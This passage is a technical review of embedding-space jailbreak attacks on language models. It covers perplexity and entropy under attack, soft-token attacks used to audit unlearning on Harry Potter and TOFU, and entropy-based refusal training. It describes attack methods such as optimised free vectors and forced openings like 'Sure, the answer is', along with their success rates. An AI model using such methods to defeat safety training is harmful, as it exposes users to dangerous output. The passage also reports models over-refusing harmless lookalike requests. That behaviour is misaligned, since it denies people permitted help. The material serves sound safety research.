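The answers with and without the attack differ most obviously in content. Many of Llama 2's answers to harmful requests must have been refusals without the attack, but under attack the model produced guides, emails and descriptions of software. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, and a guide with numbered steps repeats its own format. A better comparison would be between the attacked answers and the model's normal answers to similar but harmless requests. If a guide to fraud under attack had the same perplexity as a guide to gardening without it, the low perplexity would be a property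 of guides rather than of the attack. Later studies use entropy to make a different comparison, testing whether the model is more confident in its refusals than in its harmful answers.

The attacked model also didn't have to produce the opening of its answers. According to the appendix, the researchers generated the answers after the request, the free vectors and the chosen opening. The first words of an answer are often the least certain, because they determine what sort of answer it will be. Suppose a model gives each of the first ten tokens of an answer a probability of 0.5 and each of the next ninety a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of all hundred tokens is about 1.18, but that of the last ninety alone is 1.11. If the reported perplexities included the first words of the unattacked answers but not those of the attacked ones, this could account for part of the difference.

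The ready-made opening might have been enough without the free vectors. *Soft Prompt Threats* compares prompting with and without the attack, so it can't separate the effect of the strange vectors from that of the opening's familiar words. To do that, researchers would need to generate answers from the same request and opening without the vectors.

Repetition may have lowered the perplexity further. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues saw some of Llama 2's answers under attack degenerate into repeating the same phrase. A model that has repeated a phrase several times usually gives a high probability to repeating it again. For example, the first forty tokens of a hundred-token answer might have a probability of 0.6 each, and the other sixty might belong to a loop and have a probability of 0.99 each. The answer's perplexity would be about 1.23, compared with 1.67 if it had continued as it began,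 so it would look more confident even though the loop made it less useful.

Schwinn and colleagues suggested that adding a perplexity term for the output to the attack's objective might prevent derailing. But if that term only rewarded low perplexity, it could favour repetitive text. In the conference version, they say that starting the search from a repeated character often led to the same character repeating in the output, and they chose a different starting text for the two models with special defences. They don't report in either version how common repetition was in the answers whose perplexity they measured. Counting repeated phrases, or redoing the comparison without the repetitive answers, would show how much of the effect repetition explains.

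Low perplexity doesn't make an answer correct or even relevant. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the answers were correct, or whether the attack makes models invent more. In one of their examples, selected for low perplexity and high toxicity, the request was about getting away with a killing, and Llama 2 replied with an introduction to fraud. The reply is fluent and harmful in tone, but it doesn't answer the request. The researchers recommend using the combination of low perplexity and high toxicity to find probable harmful answers. It may work for that purpose, but it doesn't measure the quality of the content.

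Some evidence also counts against a simple link between distance and confidence. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked a model trained to forget Harry Potter, larger changes to the vectors went with higher perplexity and fewer successful attacks, which suggests that the model becomes less confident in its answer as the input gets stranger. They interpret this pattern as overfitting, in which the search makes the opening of the answer very probable but makes what follows less probable. This is the paper's only measurement of how perplexity relates to the distance the vectors moved, and it covers only harmless questions and a single model.

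### Confidence far from the data in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers shows why a network may not become less sure as its input becomes less like its training data. A classifier gives each image a probability for every category, such as "lion" or "library", and researchers usually take the highest of these as its confidence.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that classifiers would label with high confidence, without requiring the images to look like anything. They found images that people can't recognise but that classifiers assigned to familiar categories with 99.99% confidence. Some looked like television static.

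In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) separated the effect of strange images on a classifier's confidence from the effect of searching for images that raise it. They trained classifiers on standard datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Then they measured average confidence on ordinary test images, on noise, and on noise altered within a fixed limit to make the classifier as confident as possible.

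| Training data | Test images | Noise | Noise altered by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Every classifier was less confident on noise than on real images, though often still far too confident. Searching for noise on which a classifier was overconfident raised its confidence to practically 1. Both kinds of noise are far from the training data, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the search, not from distance.

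Training on plain noise didn't fully solve the problem. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give all ten categories equal probability on noise, which lowered its confidence on plain noise to 0.100, the minimum possible. Its confidence on noise altered by search was still 0.985, and fell to 0.112 only when they included such noise in the training.

They also proved that high confidence is unavoidable in a large class of networks if inputs can be made large enough. The proof applies to ReLU networks, whose basic operation is to replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the score of category k is a linear function of the input x plus a constant:

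fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a straight line outward from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. There are only finitely many regions, and so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the scores of the leading category k and any other category j is

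fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α (vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

For almost every x, the leading category has a strictly larger v · x than the others, so each gap grows in proportion to α. The confidence in category k is 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gapⱼ)), where the sum runs over the other categories. As the gaps grow, the exponentials shrink to zero and the confidence approaches 1. The only other condition is that no two categories have the same v within a region, and Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak.

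The toy model with "Sure" and "No" works the same way. At the point (α, α), the log-odds are 3α − 4. They equal 5 when α is 3, which gives a probability of 99.3%, and 11 when α is 5, which gives 99.998%. The pancake request is the same in both cases, and the confidence grows only because the numbers in the vector are bigger.

Hein and colleagues checked the prediction by scaling up random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Embedding-space attacks have no such limit, so the theorem at first seems more relevant to embeddings than to images.

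Such overconfidence depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues show that a network whose scores depend on the distance to known examples spreads its probability almost evenly across the categories when the input is far from all of those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category to a ReLU classifier and proves that this category comes to dominate the original ones far from the data.

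### Why the proof does not cover transformers

The theorem doesn't apply to the usual language models, because their design breaks the step in which the gaps grow with α. A transformer contains normalisation layers, which rescale each vector before the next operation uses it. In one common form, the layer divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates:

norm(x) = x / √( (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d )

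Multiplying x by α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α, so the result stays the same. Both (3, 3) and (300, 300) become (1, 1). Adding this layer to the toy model would remove the benefit of moving outward from (1, 1), because every point on that line would again give "Sure" a probability of 27%. The attacker could still change the direction of x, but even the best direction would only raise the probability to about 30%.

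A real transformer is more complicated, because each block adds its output to the vector it received and the model combines information from many positions. Its attention layers also multiply parts of the input by one another, so it doesn't divide the input space into regions where the scores are linear. Transformers usually have a final normalisation layer just before they compute the scores for the next token. This layer bounds the length of the vector, which the model then multiplies by fixed weights, so the differences between the scores are bounded too. In a model with this layer, no input can push the probability of a token arbitrarily close to 1.

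This shows only that the proof fails for transformers, not that their confidence stays low on strange inputs. The bound on the scores may be high enough to easily allow a probability of 0.9999, and language models do reach very high probabilities on ordinary text. Normalisation removes the guarantee that a longer vector eventually produces certainty. An attacker must instead find a direction that works, and the success rates of embedding-space attacks show that gradient descent can find one quickly.

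### When predictions become more cautious

Other experiments suggest that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs that weren't chosen to make them fail. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training set to varying degrees. To measure the difference, they trained a small separate model to tell the two sets apart, with scores ranging from 0.5 if it couldn't to 1 if it always could. This measure doesn't rely on the networks' errors, so it avoids the circularity of treating inputs as distant because the networks failed on them.

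As the data became more different from the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction a network could make if it ignored the input. If half of the training images show cats, 30% dogs and 20% birds, the constant solution predicts those probabilities for every image. It is usually a cautious prediction with high entropy. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in DistilBERT, a small transformer, when they trained it to classify Amazon reviews.

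They looked for the cause in image classifiers and found that unfamiliar inputs produced smaller and smaller signals in later layers, because a layer responds strongly to patterns that were common in training and weakly to others. The output then depended mostly on constants stored in the network, which happened to produce something close to the optimal constant solution.

This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which covers inputs multiplied by an ever larger number. Kang and colleagues used rotated, noisy or differently drawn images and reviews from a different source. The lower confidence on plain noise in the table fits their pattern. They also found exceptions, and name adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a network, as one. Embedding-space attacks are of this kind, so the tendency towards caution offers little protection against them.

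For a language model, the optimal constant solution would be the overall frequency of each token in the training text. A model that reverted to it completely would produce common words in a nearly random order, with high entropy at every step. The attacked models in *Soft Prompt Threats* mostly did not do this. One reason may be that most of their input was ordinary text. An attack might add a single free vector to a request and follow it with an opening, both in plain English. The model then adds more ordinary text to the context as it answers. By the end of a hundred-token answer, the free vector is one position among more than a hundred, and the rest looks like a document that pretraining would have taught the model to continue.

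## Whether an embedding-space attack reveals what a model knows or supplies it

If free vectors can make a model write almost anything, then low perplexity on a harmful answer may reflect what the attacker put in, not what the model had learned. Harmful requests are a poor way to test this, because nobody has a list of what a model learned about fraud, for example, and few people can tell a correct answer from an invented one. Models that have supposedly forgotten something specific make a better test.

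### Unlearned models as a test case

Unlearning is further training intended to make a model lose chosen knowledge, such as personal data or the contents of a novel. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model that behaves just like one retrained from scratch without the data. Approximate unlearning, the usual choice for language models, aims to come close to this.

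Researchers who attack an unlearned model know the right answer to each question and can check how often the model gave it before the unlearning. They can also leave the answer out of the attack's target. For example, to test whether a model still knows the name of the village near Hogwarts, they can search for vectors that make its answer begin with "Indeed, the village is named" and see whether it continues with "Hogsmeade". If it does, either the name survived in the weights or the attack supplied it.

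### The Harry Potter and TOFU results

Schwinn and colleagues ran this test on a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, along with affirmative openings that didn't contain those answers, and reviewed everything by hand. An answer counted as correct if it included the right keyword. The original Llama 2 answered 19 of the 55 questions correctly (34.5%). The unlearned model answered two (3.6%), or 17 (30.9%) under the best attack.

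The percentages with and without the attack aren't comparable, so they don't show that the attack recovered nearly everything. The figures for the two models without an attack come from one answer per question. For the attack, Schwinn and colleagues generated an answer at each of 100 steps of the search, and one correct answer was enough. The best attack also used answers from the model's intermediate layers, which gave it more chances. With answers from the final layer alone, the best score was 25.5%.

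Repeated attempts account for much of the attack's success. When Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 random answers per question from the unlearned model without the attack, at least one was correct for 27.8% of questions at the best of five temperatures. Combining sampling with the attack gave 38.2%, above the original model's 34.5%, but the original model would presumably also have scored higher with 100 attempts.

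The average success per answer is a fairer comparison. It was 3.6% for random sampling and 9.7% for the attack, counting only attempts in which the attack got the opening it aimed for. By this measure, the attack closed only about a fifth of the gap between the unlearned model and the original. Some of the successes also included irrelevant output. When asked for the name of the three-headed dog, the attacked model produced several emoji before "Fluffy", which a keyword rule counts as correct.

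The other test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the whole benchmark and then used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of the data. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the answers to be forgotten, making them less probable. Gradient difference does the same while continuing to train on the rest. The attacks' target was always "Sure, the answer is". The researchers scored the model's answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Without an attack, the score was 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. Attacks raised it to at least 0.49 on the questions used to find them. On unseen questions, universal attacks scored between 0.46 and 0.52.

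Word overlap can increase without any recovered knowledge. Suppose the reference answer is "The author was born in Lisbon" and the model writes "The author was born in Madrid". Five of the six words match, but the only informative one is wrong. An attack could raise the score just by making the model answer in a full sentence. The TOFU attack scores also combine many answers per question. Schwinn and colleagues describe the combined score as the lowest score among those answers, but if they meant the highest, as the Harry Potter test suggests, repeated attempts will also have raised it.

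### Vectors can carry text that a model never learned

Chen and colleagues object that these attacks are too powerful to show what a model knows. They searched for vectors that made a model produce a complete answer, starting with one vector and doubling the number, up to 16, whenever the search failed. If unlearning had worked, an unlearned model should need more vectors than one that still knew the answer. The table shows the average number needed for answers about TOFU's fictitious authors.

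| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were above 3, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, Llama 2 needed hardly more vectors than the model trained on TOFU, even though Llama 2 predates the benchmark and can't have learned facts about its fictional authors. With a longer search, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

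Random strings show more clearly that an attack can supply text the model doesn't know. Chen and colleagues picked characters at random from the 94 visible ones on a standard keyboard and gave the model only free vectors, with no request. One vector made a model reproduce strings of 150 characters, and ten vectors were enough for more than 400 characters. Some searches failed and had to restart, but none more than ten times. Each character carries log₂ 94, or about 6.6, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, so a string of 150 characters carries about 980 bits. The model can't have learned these random strings, so the information must have come from the vector.

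In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a single vector can hold. They placed one trainable vector before a text and adjusted it, with the model's weights fixed, to make the text as probable as possible. They counted a text as reconstructed if the model's top choice was right for more than 99% of the tokens, given the correct preceding text each time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit was 1,568 tokens both for passages from old books and for fan fiction published after the model's release, and 792 tokens for random words.

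A vector can encode a longer passage of prose than of random words because the model predicts part of the prose without help. To isolate the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the text's cross-entropy with the vector from its cross-entropy without it. The reduction was about 4,900 bits for the old books, 4,800 for the fan fiction and 4,500 for the random words, so a vector's capacity hardly depended on whether the model might have seen the text before. Total capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 vectors the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens.

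Ordinary text can also carry information into a model, though less of it per token. An earlier study had optimised a 100-token prefix to recover answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimated that this prefix could hold about 1,500 bits and that the recovered answers required about 1,430. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model until it overfitted to the test questions, and optimised a new prefix on that model using seven of those questions. This second prefix raised the original model's accuracy on the whole test from 39.9% to 53.8%.

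Feng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. The prefix might also have helped the original model choose letters in a multiple-choice test. This is a serious possibility because, on the same test, an attack of this kind gave an accuracy of 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3% when the unlearned model had to write the answer out. Optimising a prefix on the original model itself would show how much help with choosing letters contributes.

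### Why a short target limits what the attack can supply

The objection is strongest when the attacker's target contains the answer, because the search can then encode the answer in the vectors, and success isn't evidence of what the weights contain. Schwinn and colleagues used short affirmative openings as targets in their tests. Chen and colleagues didn't test such openings, although they suggest that a partial answer might be enough to recover harmful information.

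If each of the 55 Harry Potter answers took 20 bits, the total of 1,100 bits would fit easily into a single vector of the size that Kuratov and colleagues measured, so capacity alone doesn't rule out that the attack supplied the answers. But a search can encode only the information available to it, which for Schwinn and colleagues' search was the questions, the openings and the unlearned model. The name Hogsmeade appeared in neither the question nor the opening, so if the vector encoded it, the name must have come from the model's weights.

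This argument doesn't cover the prefix attack that Feng and colleagues studied. That attack also rewards the prefix for making the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original model's, so knowledge could pass from the original model into the prefix. Embedding-space attacks without this reward don't have this problem.

The tests on unseen questions support the same conclusion. Schwinn and colleagues used a quarter of the Harry Potter questions to find one universal vector, which then obtained correct answers to 28.6% of the rest. Their universal attacks on Llama 2's safety training also worked on most of the harmful requests not used in the search. Unless the requests overlap, a vector found using other requests can't contain the instructions for a new one, so the content of the new answer must come from the weights or be made up.

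Adding vectors also made the Harry Potter attack less successful. The success rate of the best universal attack fell from 30.9% with one vector to 25.5% with twenty, and that of the best individual attack fell from 25.5% to 20%. If the vectors were supplying the answers, one would expect more of them to help. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

Several results that don't involve free vectors also suggest that the Harry Potter model had kept some of its knowledge. Plain sampling did nearly as well as the best attack. Chen and colleagues found that the model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they asked hand-paraphrased questions in a chat format. Feng and colleagues cite another study that measured how short a prompt can be and still make a model reproduce a given text. For Harry Potter material, the ratio of text length to prompt length was the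 same before and after unlearning.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) provides similar evidence from other models. Measures of the knowledge left in a model's internal activity correlated strongly with the success of two kinds of attack, across model sizes, datasets and unlearning methods. This correlation would have no obvious reason if the attacks had supplied all the answers. It might still have another cause, such as how thoroughly each unlearning method had disrupted the model.

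Marking the answers can still supply information that the search lacks. Someone who generates a hundred answers and counts a success if any is right has used the answer key to choose among them, which can add up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information per question. A model that guessed at random among 200 plausible names, without knowing the answer, would be right at least once in a hundred guesses about 39% of the time. This matters less for a name like Aragog, which few models would produce by chance, than for a common first name.

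A model may also answer unseen questions correctly by guessing if the questions have something in common. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose considerably, although the researchers expected the two sets to be unrelated. Some of the increase may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. But TOFU evidently has patterns that a model can learn from some authors and apply to others, so a universal vector might pick them up too.

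The Harry Potter evidence therefore suggests that the attack revealed some surviving knowledge, though less than the comparison of 30.9% with 34.5% implies. The TOFU scores are much harder to interpret.

### Controls that would separate the two explanations

The most useful comparison is with a model that never saw the forgotten material but otherwise had the same training, which Feng and colleagues call the retain model. For TOFU, this would be Llama 2 fine-tuned on the other 99% of the data. It would know how TOFU answers are worded and which answers are common, but nothing specific about the missing authors. If the attack with "Sure, the answer is" also raised the retain model's score to about 0.49, the increase in the unlearned model would not be evidence of surviving knowledge. If the retain model stayed near 0.30, most of the increase would probably come from what the unlearned model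 still knew.

Chen and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model that had not been fine-tuned, which is close to this control, but they gave the search the full answers as targets. Attacking the same model with short targets would be more informative. For Harry Potter, there is almost no suitable control, because almost any large model will have been trained on text about him. Fictitious facts avoid this problem if the model is older than the dataset.

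*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also recommends comparing the internal representations of unlearned and retrained models, as well as their outputs, because a model can appear to have forgotten something while recoverable traces of it remain.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) used related controls well before the unlearning debate. Zhong and colleagues optimised input vectors to help BERT, an early language model, complete facts such as a person's place of birth. The vectors raised its accuracy to 48.6%, from 31.1% with prompts written by hand. But they were optimised on other facts of the same kind, so they might have learned which answers were common, such as French, which made up 60% of the native languages in the data. The researchers repeated the process on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned no facts, and still obtained some correct answers.

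Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that simple models could predict from the search data alone from the rest. Compared with handwritten prompts, the optimised vectors raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the predictable facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from patterns in the data, but the vectors also seem to have drawn out knowledge that the handwritten prompts missed. Zhong and colleagues caution that a better method might have predicted some of the harder facts too. TOFU's questions could be divided in the same way, using a model trained on the retained authors to identify those that are easy to guess.

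As with the harmful requests, the ready-made opening alone could have produced some of the correct answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) makes this quite plausible. The study trained models to use certain facts while denying that they knew them, and the most effective ways of extracting the facts relied on starting the model's answer for it, which requires no free vectors. Giving an unlearned model the opening with no vectors, and then with random ones, would show what the search contributes.

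Every model in such a comparison should have the same number of attempts. Feng and colleagues also recommend that researchers limit and report how much information an attack can inject, which they call an injection budget. Ordinary prompts have a smaller budget than vectors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses ordinary prompts to test models unlearned on TOFU and scores how much of the reference answer each response reveals. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that process images, keeps the data for building an attack separate from the test data. It also reports results without the attack and on matched control examples, so that a general change in how the model follows instructions isn't mistaken for recovered knowledge.

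A control can also use a single model. An attacker could force the unlearned model to name Hogsmeade, then an invented village with the same number of tokens, and compare how many search steps each takes. If the correct name were consistently easier to force across many questions and invented alternatives, that would suggest the knowledge survived, even though the attack's target contained the answer. The invented names would need to be as plausible as the correct ones, since a likely-sounding name may be easier to force for reasons unrelated to the books. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) suggests a similar check for memorised text, using a model that was not trained on the text as the baseline.

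### What forced text says about confidence

The random strings show why low perplexity alone isn't evidence of what a model tends to write. Without help, no model can achieve an average perplexity below 94 per character on strings whose characters are drawn uniformly from a set of 94. But if one free vector makes the model produce a 150-character string half of the time, its perplexity on that string is about 1.005 per character. That perplexity is low only because the attacker controls the input. Anyone who didn't know about the vector would conclude that the model tends to write the string.

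The measure that Kuratov and colleagues used can separate the two. If x is the request with any opening already in place, v the free vectors and y the text that follows, the vectors contribute

G = log₂ p(y | x, v) − log₂ p(y | x)

bits. Suppose a harmful answer of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 1.1 with the vectors. If its perplexity without them is 1.2, G is only about 13 bits, and the model already found the answer highly predictable after that opening. If its perplexity without them is 8, G is about 286 bits, and nearly all of the confidence depends on the vectors. The reported perplexity would be 1.1 in both cases.

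This affects the finding that harmful answers had lower perplexity under attack. The search forced only the opening of each answer, and Schwinn and colleagues excluded the opening when they measured perplexity, so the arbitrary-text objection doesn't apply directly to the words that followed. The model generated those words from its own probabilities, but with the vectors still in its context. Computing G for those words would show whether the vectors kept raising the model's confidence after the opening or had an effect only until it was in place.

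## Whether models are surer of refusals than of harmful answers

The low perplexity of answers under embedding-space attack suggests that a model can be more confident in a harmful answer than in its usual one. Shen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025, based on a test of 1,000 jailbreak attempts in which four models had higher average entropy when writing harmful answers than when refusing. They inferred that models "know" when to refuse.

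The entropy gap appears in all four models, but it may come largely from the stock wording of refusals. If so, it is weak evidence of whether a model is uncertain when it gives a harmful answer.

### The size of the gap

The table shows the average entropy per token for each model. Cohen's d, given here as an absolute value, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how well a single cutoff separates the groups.

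| Model | Safe answers | Harmful answers | Difference | KS statistic | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 0.569 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.303 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.476 | 0.83 |

The entropy of 0.477 for refusals is equivalent to choosing between about 1.6 equally likely tokens at each step, and the entropy of 1.161 for harmful answers is equivalent to choosing between about 3.2. Harmful answers are therefore less predictable than refusals, but still quite predictable. A uniform choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.5.

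The scores of individual safe and harmful answers overlap a good deal. The KS statistic is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the shares of safe and harmful answers that fall below it. With equal numbers of both, the best cutoff would sort about 78% of Llama 3.1's answers correctly and 65% of Llama 3.2's, compared with 50% for guessing. A cutoff for one model may fail on another, because the safe answers of Qwen2.5 3B average nearly as high as the harmful answers of Qwen2.5 7B.

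Shen and colleagues also grouped tokens by function. Words used to refuse or to mention harm, such as "sorry" and "illegal", had the lowest entropy, and words that signal compliance had the highest. They take this as a sign that models are uncertain when they comply. But their list of compliance words includes "make", "create" and "steps" as well as "sure" and "certainly". A model writing "make" in the middle of a recipe could have used many other verbs, whether or not the recipe is harmful.

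### Practice and conflict

Shen and colleagues attribute the low entropy of refusals to practice. A model refuses harmful requests over and over during safety training and learns a set of refusal templates. Its answer to a harmful request q then roughly follows a mixture of these templates:

P(answer | q) ≈ Σᵣ αᵣ × P(answer | r)

Here αᵣ is the weight of template r. Each template leaves little room for variation, so the mixture has low entropy. The team argues that a jailbreak raises the entropy by making an unfamiliar harmful answer compete with the trained refusals.

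The part about templates is plausible, but conflict is a poor explanation for high entropy throughout an answer. A model that is equally likely to refuse or comply has an entropy of about 0.69 from that choice. It has largely made the choice once it has written several words of a harmful answer, so the choice adds only about 0.002 to the average entropy per token of a 300-token answer. Yet Shen and colleagues found raised entropy throughout harmful answers, which one would also expect in ordinary prose because many words have reasonable alternatives.

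### Formula or doubt

Entropy can't distinguish uncertainty about whether to refuse from uncertainty about how to phrase the answer. A model that is certain to decline a request, but has ten equally likely first words for its explanation, has an entropy of 2.30 nats at that point. A second model that is equally likely to give one fixed refusal or one fixed compliant answer has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, so by this measure it is the more confident of the two.

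Ordinary helpful answers would make a good control. If a model's recipe for soup also has higher entropy than its refusals, high entropy is not a sign of doubt about harm. Shen and colleagues did not include such answers in their comparison or match answers for length. In their training curves, Qwen2.5 3B began with an average entropy of about 1.4, roughly the same as its average for harmful answers under attack. The training prompts came from a public safety dataset, not from the jailbreak tests. This is only weak evidence that high entropy is not specific to harmful answers, because some of the early training answers may have been harmful too.

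*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) has the missing control, at least for the first token of an answer. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety answer began with a stock refusal and then explained what was wrong with the request. In the other, each safety answer contained only the explanation. They then measured first-token entropy on 250 harmful requests, 250 ordinary requests, and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?". Each cell of the table shows the result of training with the refusal sentence on the left and without it on the right.

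| Model | Harmful | Harmless lookalikes | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 / 1.11 | 0.25 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 / 0.77 | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.64 |

With the refusal sentence in their training data, all four models were far more certain of their first token on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. Without it, every model's first-token entropy was highest on harmful requests, out of the three kinds of request. Yet according to the study's judge, the models trained on explanations alone still withheld help from at least 94% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. The very low entropy on harmful requests therefore came from the stock sentence and was not necessary for safe behaviour.

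Kim and Kim measured entropy only at the first token, where a stock phrase matters most, and didn't measure it for harmful answers. Their experiment shows that formulaic wording can produce a large entropy gap between refusals and ordinary answers, but not how much of the gap across whole answers comes from that wording.

The models with low entropy were also worse at distinguishing requests they should refuse from those they should answer. After training with the refusal sentence, the four models complied with only 37% to 49% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones in one test set, compared with 65% to 75% after training without it. Llama's compliance also fell, from 71% to 44%, when Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusal, before every explanation in the safety data.

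They also blanked out one token of a request at a time to see which tokens affected the first-token entropy, and sorted the results for Llama by hand. For the model trained on explanations alone, the entropy depended on meaningful parts of the request in 78 of 79 harmless lookalikes. For the model trained with the refusal sentence, this was true of only seven, and in 48 others the entropy depended on words that merely sounded risky. So a model can be highly confident in a refusal because of one word like "shoot", even if the question is about photography.

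### Low entropy as a training reward

Shen and colleagues used the gap to train the models further, without any labels for harm. For each of about 15,000 prompts, the model wrote four answers. The reward r for each answer was the negative of its average entropy, so the most predictable answer got the highest reward. Training then made answers with an above-average reward more likely, according to their advantage:

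Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four rewards) / standard deviation of the four rewards

For example, four answers with average entropies of 0.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 have advantages of about 1.7, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.8. Training therefore strongly favours the first answer. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the change.

The method made the models refuse more often under attack. Averaged over 20 attacks, the defence success rate rose from 84.3% to 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 95.6% to 100% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 84.7% to 98.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 82.8% to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Random rewards had almost no effect, and rewarding high entropy instead lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 to 72.1%. Most scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same or rose slightly.

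Attacks that adapt to the trained model succeeded more often. The defence rate on the two Qwen models was between 71% and 89% against an adaptive attack based on random search, although the paper's abstract gives a rate of at least 89% for adaptive attacks as well.

These results are good evidence that low entropy and refusal go together. The reward compares answers to the same prompt, which removes one problem with the original comparison, where the safe and harmful answers may have come from different kinds of attack. But the reward depends only on how predictable an answer is, so if all four answers to a prompt were harmful, it would reinforce the most predictable one. It works as safety training only if the model already refuses some of the time and its refusals are formulaic.

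The same reward can make a model refuse too much. Shen and colleagues stopped after 30 training steps because further training added little safety and raised the risk of refusing harmless requests. Mathematics scores also began to fall with longer training. The team tested general abilities, but not compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim's results suggest that excessive refusal would be easiest to see on those requests.

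### Reconciling the gap with low perplexity

The entropy gap seems to contradict the perplexity finding by Schwinn and colleagues, but several differences between the two studies could explain this.

The choice between entropy and perplexity is probably not the most important one. When Shen and colleagues rewarded low perplexity instead of low entropy in a variant of their training, the defence rate still rose to 98.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 97.6% for Qwen2.5 3B. So when the models sampled several answers to a prompt, the refusals must usually have had lower perplexity as well as lower entropy.

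Under greedy decoding the two measures can disagree more. The model always picks the most probable token, whose negative log-probability is never greater than the entropy and may be much smaller. A refusal might continue with "can't" or "cannot", each with a probability of 0.5, so the entropy and the negative log-probability are both 0.69. In a harmful guide, one word might have a probability of 0.8 and a hundred alternatives 0.002 each. The entropy there is 1.42, but the negative log-probability of the most probable word is only 0.22. The refusal therefore has lower entropy than the guide but higher perplexity. Shen and colleagues give no decoding settings for their entropy comparison, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

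The baseline is a more important difference. Shen and colleagues compared harmful answers with refusals, whereas Schwinn and colleagues compared a model's answers under attack with its answers without the attack. Their Mistral model had no safety training, so its answers without the attack were probably not stock refusals, and its lower perplexity under attack doesn't contradict the entropy gap. The Llama 2 result conflicts with the gap most clearly, because that model probably refused most of the harmful requests without an attack. Even that conflict would disappear if Schwinn and colleagues computed perplexity with the pretrained model, since refusals are rare in ordinary text.

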